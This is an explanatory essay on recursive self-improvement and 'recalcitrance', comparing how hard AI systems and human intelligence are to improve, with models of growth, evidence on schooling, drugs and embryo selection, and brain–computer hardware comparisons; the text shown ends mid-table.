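# Recursive self-improvement and whether AI systems are easier to improve than humans

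## What recalcitrance means and how it sets the speed of improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. How fast this could happen depends on how much effort it takes to make a given system more intelligent by a given amount, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called recalcitrance in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Much of the disagreement over how quickly AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it is about whether machines have less recalcitrance than humans, and whether their recalcitrance rises as they improve.

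The argument behind recalcitrance predates the term. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than any human could, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry and that machines would design all of its successors. He also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes this condition along with the rest of the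 argument.

Good's word "unquestionably" is doubtful. A machine could beat every human engineer at designing machines and still find each improvement harder than the last, so that its designs kept getting better but more and more slowly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Good directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop stalls for lack of something that cleverness alone does not provide, such as data or computing power.

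### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom wrote the relation as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R. Here I is the system's intelligence, treated as if it were a single number. Optimization power, O, is the skilled effort that people or the system itself put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance, R, is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If a team puts in ten units of effort a month and each unit of intelligence takes five, the system gains two units a month. Doubling the effort or halving the recalcitrance would raise that to four.

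Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, marks the equation "true by definition" in *Superintelligence 6*. That seems right, so we can't use the equation to predict anything until we specify how optimization power and recalcitrance change as intelligence grows.

At the start, nearly all of O comes from the people building the system. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point where the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. Before then, the feedback can be tiny. Grace imagines Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's own staff use it too, but for perhaps 0.5% of their working hours, so the company saves 0.05% of its time and makes its next improvements about 1.0005 times as fast.

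Past the crossover, O depends mostly on I. The usual assumption is that more intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), calls this the proportionality thesis. The thesis is open to doubt, but if it holds, the speed of improvement depends on R.

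### Three worked cases

Suppose the system supplies all the effort, so that O = I. If I and R both start at 1 and time is measured in years, intelligence starts growing at one unit a year in every case. R can then stay constant, rise in proportion to intelligence, or fall as intelligence grows.

| Recalcitrance | Growth equation | Intelligence after t years | At one month | At 0.9 years | Time for successive doublings |
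|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, R = 1 | dI/dt = I | e^t | 1.087 | 2.46 | 8.3 months each |
| Rising, R = I | dI/dt = 1 | 1 + t | 1.083 | 1.9 | 12, 24, 48 months |
| Falling, R = 1/I | dI/dt = I² | 1/(1 − t) | 1.091 | 10 | 6, 3, 1.5 months |

With constant recalcitrance, the system grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. With rising recalcitrance, it gets better at the work exactly as fast as the work gets harder, so the two effects cancel and progress follows a straight line. With falling recalcitrance, each gain makes the system more able and the next gain easier, and the formula has no finite value at one year. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach that point; they expect the formula to stop fitting some time before. In the one-month column, the three systems differ by less than 1%, so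 an observer could not tell from early measurements which path a real system was on.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) argues against Bostrom using the case where recalcitrance rises with intelligence. Benthall lets both optimization power (O) and recalcitrance (R) grow linearly with intelligence, each with its own slope and starting value, and shows that the speed of improvement then approaches a constant, the slope of O divided by the slope of R. The reason for expecting R to rise is that a system makes the easy discoveries first and has to search harder for the rest. Benthall concedes that this is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion. The paper also unfairly claims that Bostrom never mentions recalcitrance rising with intelligence. Grace's summary of the same Bostrom chapter repeatedly mentions diminishing returns, for diet, drugs and eventually software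 copies of human brains.

Recalcitrance falls when the same effort produces ever larger gains. In Bostrom's case, a team of fixed size keeps doubling a system's power at regular intervals. Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, notes that Bostrom's example was Moore's law, the long run of regular doublings in computer chips, and replies that the effort going into chips was growing too. The example may therefore not show falling recalcitrance.

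Hoffman also puts all the cases on one line by writing growth as proportional to I raised to some power. Power 0 gives the straight line, power 1 the exponential, and anything above 1 reaches infinity in finite time. The stretch between 0 and 1 is easy to forget. If recalcitrance rises only as the square root of intelligence, the power is one half and the system stands at 2.1 after 0.9 years. Its yearly gains keep growing even though every step costs more than the last. (Economists estimate a close relative of this power, the return to research, from the historical record.)

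Only evidence about R can show which of these cases holds, because the equation allows all of them. Writers also define "explosion" differently. Benthall counts exponential growth as an explosion, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capability that goes to infinity in finite time, so the constant case is an explosion only under Benthall's definition.

### The missing unit of intelligence

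This arithmetic treats intelligence as a number, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Benthall objects that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance. A commenter under Grace's post asks whether one computer is twice as smart as another because it calculates twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by a fixed amount because it can predict the weather a few days further ahead.

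The choice of scale can decide whether recalcitrance appears to rise or fall. Ord uses the example of chess, where a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other, and a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. Suppose a team works equally hard for three years on a chess program and gains 100 points, then 90, then 80. Measured in Elo, each year's work adds less than the year before. But the same work adds more each year when measured by the program's odds of beating an opponent who started level with it and never improves. Those odds rise from even to 1.8 to 1, then 3.0 to 1, then 4.7 to 1.

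A claim that returns to AI research are diminishing is therefore incomplete without a scale. Whether progress goes to infinity by some date depends less on the scale. Ord points out that if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, its logarithm does so by the same date, so the falling case in the table would still go to infinity if it were measured in Elo instead of odds. This isn't true of every change of scale. If the average time between a system's mistakes goes to infinity, its accuracy only reaches 100%, and there is nothing explosive about a system that always gets a certain kind of task right.

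In practice, researchers fix the task and measure the resources needed to complete it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) measures research capability by how far the cost of completing a set list of tasks to a set standard has dropped. Economists often track algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to reach a given capability. Both can be measured, but Ord remarks that equations built on efficiency model an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. The choice of tasks also matters. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could accelerate in the narrow skills that improve algorithms without accelerating in the broader skills that the economy relies on.

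### What there is to improve

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, which store what they have learned in billions of numbers called weights. To set the weights, a training program gives the network a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next fragment with the real one, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. Developers then refine the model for particular kinds of work in post-training, often by having it attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever led to good answers. After that, the weights usually stay fixed. Running the finished model is called inference, and a model often answers better when it uses more computing power at this stage, for instance by reasoning at greater length. Ordinary software called a scaffold, or harness, gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

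Developers can raise capability at any of these places, but the time required varies widely. Ord estimates that one cycle of the loop takes seconds for a better scaffold, months for a better method of initial training, and decades for a successor to today's chip-making machines. The second International AI Safety Report (2026) found that gains increasingly come from what developers do after initial training. A model therefore has a separate recalcitrance for each part that somebody might improve, and it is a little misleading to speak of a single one for the whole model. A part that is easy to improve may also be the first to reach its limit.

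The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" varies just as much. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, report that some people apply the phrase to any feedback from AI to AI development, others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to a fully autonomous process. In Cunningham's collection, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic use it in the last sense, for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Clark elsewhere calls this the "maximalist" version and distinguishes it from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies.

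A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, makes another distinction, between an "easy" version in which AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs, and a "hard" version in which a system rebuilds itself into something more efficient while keeping its memories and goals. Ord uses the term for all of this, including cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. This broad sense is the most useful for asking about recalcitrance because it doesn't assume an answer.

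### Being capable and being easy to improve

How capable a system is and how easy it is to improve are separate properties. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any human, but there is no easy way to make it smarter. Arguments about the advantages of machines often show only that machines are more capable, even when they are presented as showing that machines are easier to improve. Suppose a company moves a model to chips that run it twice as fast, so it does twice the work in a day. If that work is AI research, optimization power also rises and progress speeds up. But the next improvement still takes as much work as before, so recalcitrance (R) has not changed. Good's argument has the same gap, because it goes from a machine that is better at designing to an intelligence explosion without establishing how hard each further improvement would be.

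Burtsev expresses the distinction mathematically. A small gain in AI's research ability makes later research more productive, but only part of that boost remains after testing, training and release. Further progress also becomes harder because the easy ideas have already been used. Whether the gain compounds depends on the remaining boost divided by the added difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gain makes research 12% more productive, three quarters of that boost remains, and further progress becomes 10% harder. The ratio is 9 to 10, so the effect of the gain fades over successive rounds. If progress became only 8% harder, the ratio would be 9 to 8 and the effect would compound.

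The ratio can cross 1 at a low level of capability, or never. In the simplest form of the theory, more money and more researchers speed up progress without changing the ratio. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether AI improvement has become self-sustaining.

### Lower than whose?

The claim that machines have less recalcitrance than humans could mean different things. It could mean that researchers who spent the same effort on a single brain and a single model could raise the model's intelligence more. It could also mean that a model can change itself more than a person can. People study and practise but cannot rewire their own neurons at will. A model with access to its own weights and the computers to retrain them could in principle go further, though most models in use today have neither unless a developer provides them.

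The remaining comparison is between human society and an AI research effort. Societies have become more capable through schools, writing and institutions, but Grace, summarising Bostrom, writes that a vast effort to organise people better makes the world only around a couple of percent more productive each year. Burtsev places recursive self-improvement at this level too, arguing that it is a property of a whole research system, including its models, people, computers and testing procedures. The two sides of the comparison overlap, because AI companies are part of human society and draw on its people, chips and money.

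The same fact can matter a lot for one of these comparisons and not at all for another. Copying a model a thousand times doesn't make any copy smarter, but it could add a thousand workers to a research effort. Benthall restates Bostrom's claim as recalcitrance being lower for machines "because of the physical properties of computers", which is mostly a claim about single brains and single models. An argument for an intelligence explosion needs a claim about the whole research effort, and about whether its recalcitrance is rising or falling. In the rising case, a machine with a tenth of the recalcitrance would gain ten units a year instead of one, but its progress would still be linear.

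## How hard it is to raise human intelligence

People were trying to make themselves smarter long before computers existed, so there is a long record of how hard human intelligence is to raise, which Bostrom calls its recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6* and *SRG 4*, an earlier post from the same reading group, summarise what he expects from each method. He expects steeply diminishing returns from better diet and public health, but thinks drugs may still offer a few easy wins. He expects genetic enhancement to get easier as the methods improve and then harder again, a pattern he calls U-shaped recalcitrance. He thinks brain-computer implants are unlikely to produce superintelligence. The evidence since 2014 mostly fits these expectations, although the gains from genetics are still predictions.

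### Schooling

School is the method with the best evidence. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 142 estimates from 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. It reports gains in IQ points, where the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Clever children tend to stay in school longer, which would produce a correlation even if school did nothing, so the paper included only studies designed to account for this.

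The estimates depend heavily on the study design. Studies that tested the same people before and after their schooling diverged estimated a gain of 1.2 points per extra year of school. Studies of changes in the law estimated 2.1 points. One of these used a Norwegian reform of the 1960s that added two years of compulsory school in some districts before others, and found a gain of 3.7 points per extra year when the men later took the army's test. Comparisons of children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school gave 5.2 points, but this figure deserves the least weight because the pooled studies did not follow the children into adulthood. In these comparisons, the gain was larger on tests of reading, arithmetic and other taught material (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8).

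The gains from schooling last surprisingly well. In the law-change studies, they were about as large for people in their seventies as for people of 18, though in the before-and-after studies the benefit of a year of schooling shrank from 2.2 points at 18 to 0.5 at 83. The effects of preschool programmes, by contrast, tend to fade by early adulthood.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that tests whether the benefits of successive years of school add up, and they suspect that each additional year adds less. Even if the benefits do add up fully, two more years of school for everyone would raise IQ by about 2 to 4 points, based on the study designs that follow people into adulthood. The next generation would also have to spend two more years in school to get the same gain.

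It is also unclear what has improved. Psychologists use "g" for the general ability thought to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Coaching can raise a pupil's score on a test without changing g. Most of the pooled studies measured performance on particular tests, so they can't show whether g changed. But scores rose on tests of reasoning and memory as well as vocabulary, which is some evidence that coaching doesn't explain all of the gains.

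### The rise in test scores

The same doubt applies to the largest gain on record. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. By 2014, *SRG 4* had reported that the trend might be ending.

A rise of three IQ points a decade adds up to 24 points over eighty years, so the average person at the start of that period would score 76 by the standards of the end. It is hard to believe that most people were that much less intelligent then, so at least part of the rise probably comes from greater familiarity with abstract puzzles and tests.

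Some of it may well be real. The proposed causes include better nutrition, smaller families and less lead in children's blood. All of these reduce harm that was holding brains back, so the gains would stop once the harm was gone. A commenter under the post roughly estimated that falling lead levels added perhaps five points in the United States between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. After that, so little lead was left that removing more made hardly any difference. Flynn doubts that nutrition contributed much after about 1950.

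### Drugs

Caffeine and modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, let people work when they would otherwise be tired, but they have much less to restore in a rested person. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, add that sleep has poorly understood functions besides saving energy, so going without it may cause hidden harm. Sugar also helps a little, because raising blood glucose improves performance on demanding mental tasks.

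The most encouraging number in *SRG 4* is a guess by Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher who studies cognitive enhancers. Branwen would not be surprised if the supplement creatine gave ordinary people three extra IQ points. The post also notes that quite a few substances once looked promising and then seem to have dropped out of the research, as one would expect if the early results were flukes. A drug's effect ends when the drug wears off, and a larger dose usually causes side effects before it adds more ability.

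### Choosing between embryos

Genetic selection is the biological method with the most room to grow. In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs and transfers one of the embryos. A company can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* points out that this procedure changes no genes. The parents can therefore choose only among the embryos they produce.

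About half of the genetic variation in a population also appears among the children of a single couple. If a score accounts for a share s of the variation in IQ, the embryos' predicted IQs therefore have a standard deviation of about 15 × √(s/2) points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gives an expected gain of about 1.54 × 15 × √(s/2) points over an average embryo.

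Estimates of s differ. The genetic studies that *SRG 4* lists could predict only 1 or 2% of the variation. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical post, simulates a score that captures 14%. The American company Nucleus Genomics reports about 19%. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that common variants could explain at most a little over 33% with ordinary tests.

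| Share of IQ variation captured | Basis | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Published studies around 2014 | 1.7 points | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 14% | Sceptical simulation | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 19% | Nucleus, 2026 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 33% | Ceiling for common variants | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |

Embryo selection seems to fit Bostrom's U-shaped curve, in which recalcitrance first falls and then rises. It has been falling, as better prediction has roughly tripled the gain from ten embryos since 2014. But going from today's best score to the ceiling would add little more than two points. Going from five embryos to a hundred only about doubles the gain, and few couples could produce a hundred.

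All these numbers are predictions about children nobody has tested. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus checked its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in a British database. The company's headline figure of 14.3 points is the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, about twice what parents would gain over an average embryo. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could tell which embryo would have the highest adult IQ, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says there is too little evidence that polygenic screening is safe and effective to offer it to patients at all.

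A polygenic score may also partly measure upbringing, since parents provide both a child's genes and its home. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tests this by comparing siblings, who share a home, and argues that the genetic effects are direct rather than a result of upbringing. This is the right comparison for choosing among embryos, which are also siblings, though the models still only predict test scores.

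A lack of customers may not be what limits embryo selection for intelligence. Live Science (2026) names four companies selling polygenic embryo selection. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

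### Four rounds in a century

Carl Shulman and Bostrom projected that embryo selection alone would have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, and that large effects were possible over several generations. MIRI's *New Paper* gives the abstract of their study.

Embryo selection is slow because each round takes a human generation. If parents select an embryo today and each child does the same at 25, selections happen in years 0, 25, 50 and 75, and the fourth child reaches 25 as the century ends. At Nucleus's figure of 7.2 IQ points per round, four rounds add about 29 points, roughly what the Flynn effect would have delivered in a century without any genetic selection.

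Even this assumes that both parents come from selected families every time. If each selected child later has children with somebody from an unselected family, the next generation inherits only half of the accumulated gain. The total gain over four generations is then 7.2, 10.8, 12.6 and 13.5 points, and it never exceeds 14.4.

Recursive improvement would also need the cleverer children to improve the method. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, puts the wait before a child can do productive work at close to two or even three decades. A child conceived in late 2026 might start contributing to genetics around 2050, so one trip round this loop takes about a generation. (Waiting times in AI research are much shorter, and they matter for how growth compounds.)

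In theory, many rounds of embryo selection could fit into the time it takes one child to grow up. The forum page *iterated embryo selection* sets out the steps of a proposal that Shulman described in 2009. A laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. This would allow fifty rounds in 25 years, with no people growing up in between. *SRG 4* reports Bostrom's view that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

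Iterated embryo selection is the best reason to doubt that human intelligence must stay hard to raise. The main obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Even if somebody overcomes it, crossing can only recombine genetic variants that were present in the starting embryos. After many rounds, the embryos would also have genetic scores far outside the range geneticists have studied, so the predictions might fail, and researchers would still have to wait for a child to grow up to find out.

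### Editing genes and connecting brains

Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so it would not be limited to the genes the parents passed on. Editing for intelligence is difficult because so many genes are involved. Nucleus's model uses about seven million variants, and changing any one of them would do next to nothing. A useful edit would need hundreds or thousands of precise changes, each to a variant that causes the difference rather than one that merely sits near a causal variant. One idea in *SRG 4* is "spell-checking", which would remove the rare harmful mutations that every genome carries. None of this has produced a measured gain in human intelligence. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) describes the effects of embryo editing on the species as still unclear.

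*SRG 4* lists brain-computer interfaces that relieve Parkinson's disease and let paralysed people communicate and move robot arms. These restore lost abilities, which doesn't mean they would make a healthy person cleverer. Bostrom also objects that brain surgery carries serious health risks, that eyes, ears and hands already move information in and out quite well, and that the brain has other bottlenecks. Someone reading a hard textbook, for example, is usually slowed by understanding the text rather than by seeing it. Sending thoughts straight from one brain to another looks even less promising, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

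### Why evolved brains resist simple changes

Natural selection has shaped the brain for a very long time, so any easy improvement should already be there. Bostrom and Sandberg turn this into a test for proposed enhancements, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: if the change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved that way? A proposal without a good answer probably has a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of good answer.

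People might be able to improve on what evolution produced for three reasons. The first is that the trade-offs have changed. Evolution fitted humans for life as hunter-gatherers, and a feature whose drawbacks outweighed its benefits on the savannah may be worth having now. The second is that people want things that evolution didn't select for. Natural selection favours surviving descendants, so it may have left abilities that people prize, such as skill at mathematics, well below what is possible. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this to a mediocre mechanic who could never design a car but could turn one into a tub for collecting rain. The third is that people have tools that evolution lacked, and choosing between embryos by their DNA seems to be an example. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution about this third reason, because evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers still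 can't do.

Brain size illustrates the test. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. A growing brain therefore competed with the rest of the body, and before birth with the mother, for food that was often scarce. Upright walking also limits the width of the birth canal, which severely restricted the size of a baby's head. Modern food supplies and caesarean sections have loosened both limits, so a treatment that prolonged brain growth in infancy would pass the test. A drug that replaced sleep would not, because nobody knows everything that sleep is for.

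Passing this test only makes a treatment worth looking for, and the treatment may not achieve much. In their updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) give a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive capacity. At that correlation, a brain one standard deviation larger goes with an IQ about six points higher, though size may not cause the whole difference. They are more hopeful about shifting the balance between abilities. Evolution has hardly selected for reading or formal mathematics, so fairly minor changes to the brain might improve these a great deal, perhaps while making smell or navigation somewhat worse.

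An obvious weakness of the test is that people can easily invent a story about why evolution missed something. Experiments would settle the matter, but researchers could ethically run few of them. A developer can train a model in a hundred different ways and delete the failures, but nobody may do that with children, who can't consent and would live with any mistake for the rest of their lives. The results would also be slow. Nucleus began selling its embryo service in June 2025, so the first children selected with it will not turn 18 until about 2044.

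### What society has managed without changing the brain

There is a good argument that looking only at single brains, as this section has so far, makes humans seem much harder to improve than they are. Sotala notes that people have long improved themselves recursively, to a limited extent, by using new tools and forms of organisation to invent the next ones, while the core of the brain stayed the same. *SRG 4* lists some of the large steps, including writing and printing, faster communication, money and markets, and better-run businesses and governments. Science and specialisation also belong on the list. Together, people make millions of modern computers, even though no individual knows how to make one from raw materials.

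Most of the limits above don't apply to these gains. A better method of keeping records isn't constrained by the size of the birth canal, and it can spread among adults within years. These gains also compound: if the world becomes 2% more productive each year, it will be about seven times as productive after a century. A gain of 29 IQ points after four generations of careful selection looks small by comparison, though the two can't be measured in a common unit.

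Bostrom nevertheless rates the recalcitrance of organisations as high, given how much work that 2% takes. He rates the internet's as only moderate, and expects it to rise as people use up the easy improvements. These ratings are compatible with the argument for society, because billions of people can make steady progress on something that is very hard to improve. The argument therefore shows that human society can keep getting more capable, but it only partly shows that society is easy to improve.

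How much of the gain belongs to humans is also debatable. Some of the rise in productivity comes from machines and energy, and a growing share of the thinking happens in computers. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, one commenter says there is no upper limit to the intelligence of teams of people with ever better AI. Another replies that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

An AI research effort has to outpace this whole society, including its tools, not just an individual brain. Human brains do hold society back in one way, since each child has to learn to read from scratch, and whatever experts know but haven't written down or taught is lost when they die.

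## Physical differences between computers and brains

Most of the physical limits on brains don't apply to computers. Bostrom lists the differences in a passage of *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints, and Sotala discusses many of the same ones. Both wrote before there were any capable AI systems to measure, and some of their comparisons look different now. Most of the differences they list show only that a machine can be better than a brain, not whether it is easier to improve.

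### Speed

A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as fast. Bostrom points out that the brain can't perform many more than a hundred sequential steps a second. It compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once, which works well for recognising a face but badly for a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

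This doesn't make AI think ten million times as fast as people, because a language model needs a full pass through its network to write each token, a fragment of text usually a bit shorter than a word. In *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), Artificial Analysis measured how many coding agents a computer can serve at the speeds customers typically get, which were 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second for the model in the test, DeepSeek V4 Pro. At 60 tokens a second, a two-gigahertz chip runs through about 33 million cycles per token, and the model writes perhaps twenty times as fast as a person talks. Running more agents on the same hardware makes each one slower.

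Sotala calculates that a mind running 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year. However, gains in speed add optimization power without lowering recalcitrance.

The extra speed saves time only on the parts of a project that are limited by thinking or computation. Suppose a project needs one day of thought and nine days of growing cells in a laboratory. Thinking twenty times as fast shortens the project from ten days to just over nine. If the project needed nine days of software tests instead, faster chips would shorten those too.

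The most extreme claim about speed is an argument that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) calls it the speed explosion. Suppose it takes two years of design work to double the speed of processors, and the designers are AIs running on the newest processors. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, and the next ones six months, three months and so on. These periods add up to four years, by which time there would have been infinitely many doublings. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would end the process before then.

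Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion and notes that either could happen without the other. On this view, a gain in speed alone doesn't count as a gain in intelligence. The AIs in the example never get better at design, and each doubling of speed takes them the same two years of work.

The example also assumes that only design takes time. Sotala mentions the time needed to build the computers as one possible bottleneck. If each generation also took a year to manufacture, the doublings would take 3 years, 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, never less than one year. The machines would be 64 times as fast after ten years. Growth would still be very quick, but it would be ordinary exponential growth, with no date at which the speed becomes infinite.

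Speed and intelligence are hard to separate in practice, because a model that runs twice as fast can reason for twice as long before the same deadline, and longer reasoning often gives better answers. Chalmers thinks that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

### Size

Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second at best, while light travels at 300 million metres a second. Bostrom uses these speeds to work out how large a mind can be. If a signal must cross the mind and return within 10 milliseconds, it has 5 milliseconds each way. In that time, a nerve signal covers 0.6 metres and light covers 1,500 kilometres. An electronic mind could therefore be the size of a dwarf planet. The volume Bostrom gives for it is that of a ball about 1,050 kilometres across, which is closer to what light in glass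 fibre would allow.

The calculation shows that evolution couldn't have produced a quick-thinking brain the size of a house, but it doesn't explain why human brains aren't larger, because at about 15 centimetres across they are well within the limit.

The comparison also makes a computer the size of a dwarf planet sound more unified than it would be. Ten milliseconds is two cycles for a neuron firing 200 times a second, but 20 million cycles for a two-gigahertz chip. For a signal to cross a computer and return within two of the chip's cycles, the computer could be at most 15 centimetres across, about the size of a brain. One the size of a dwarf planet would work more like many separate computers whose communication is slow relative to their processing speed.

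The calculation also does not establish that a larger mind would be more intelligent. The human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that size matters, but only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's.

The more important difference is that people can add hardware to a computer. The brain has a little under 100 billion neurons, and the size of the skull and the body's energy supply prevent it from having many more. Computers have no such limit in practice. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the most widely used AI chips of 2023 and 2024. Meta expects to have a site more than twice as large by January 2028.

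This does bear on recalcitrance, because a developer can make a more capable model by buying more of the hardware used for the last one. Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems, and he expects machine learning to qualify. Biological reproduction doesn't obviously qualify, since getting better at reproducing doesn't lead to more intelligent children. But the definition includes the word "easily", so calling machine learning extendible mostly restates the claim that machines are easy to improve. Evidence for that claim has to come from what happened when developers bought more hardware.

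A developer can use extra chips to run more copies of a finished model or let it reason for longer, but the network keeps the same number of weights. To get a bigger network, the developer has to train one, which takes months.

More chips don't always mean more speed. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which says that if a fraction f of a task can be divided among n processors, the task runs 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast. With 95% of the work divisible, a thousand processors give a speed-up of just under 20, and no number of processors can raise it to 20. Sotala suggests that the extra processors might instead act like a larger working memory, letting a mind follow more trains of thought at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) describes a similar problem in research. Two research teams may make the same discovery,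 so doubling the number of teams may not double their output as it would with factories.

### Memory and wear

People can hold only four or five chunks of information in mind at once. The coding agents in the Artificial Analysis test worked with more than 100,000 tokens of text in context, about the length of a novel. Bostrom hoped that a larger working memory could let machines intuitively grasp complicated relationships that people have to work through slowly. However, a model may not make good use of all the text in its context.

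The comparison is much less certain for long-term memory. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, around a hundredth of what a cheap smartphone holds. But Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes just to store the strengths of the connections between neurons, 80 million times the estimate Bostrom cites. The first number roughly measures what a person remembers and the second the connections that store it, and nobody knows which is fairer to compare with a computer's memory.

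Bostrom also says that transistors are more reliable than neurons, so computers need less duplication to guard against errors. He adds that brains tire after a few hours of work and begin to decline after a few decades, while microprocessors do neither. But chips wear out long before brains do. AI hardware generally lasts several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, though it says the exact lifespan is controversial.

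What can last is the software, because operators can move it to new chips. This makes improvement easier, since whatever a model has learned survives the hardware it ran on. (Copying the same model to thousands of chips at once is a separate advantage.)

### What the brain does better

The brain runs on about 20 watts. A single H100 GPU draws 700 watts at full power, according to Epoch AI, and cooling and networking add more. Whether the brain is more efficient depends on how much computation it does with those 20 watts, which is hard to estimate.

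Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the brain's computing power in floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point) per second. One is to estimate the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to do the same tasks, which gave 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Another is to start with a part of the brain that software can already imitate, such as part of the visual system, and scale up the software's computation to the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this less, because it isn't clear what those parts do or how typical they are.

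Physics also sets a rough upper limit on how fast the brain can compute. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, a limit known as Landauer's principle. The brain runs on 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can perform at most that many operations a second.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 are needed. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports three much higher estimates from a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom. These estimates rise with the level of biological detail in the simulation.

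The table converts these estimates into numbers of H100 chips, assuming each chip does very roughly 10^15 operations a second. The last column uses a figure from *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, which estimates that the world's AI chips were equivalent to 20.2 million H100s at the end of March 2026.

| Operations a second | Basis | H100s needed | Power for the chips | How many the world's chips could run |
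|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Carlsmith, low end | 0.01 | 7 watts | 2 billion |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, probably enough | 1 | 700 watts | 20 million |
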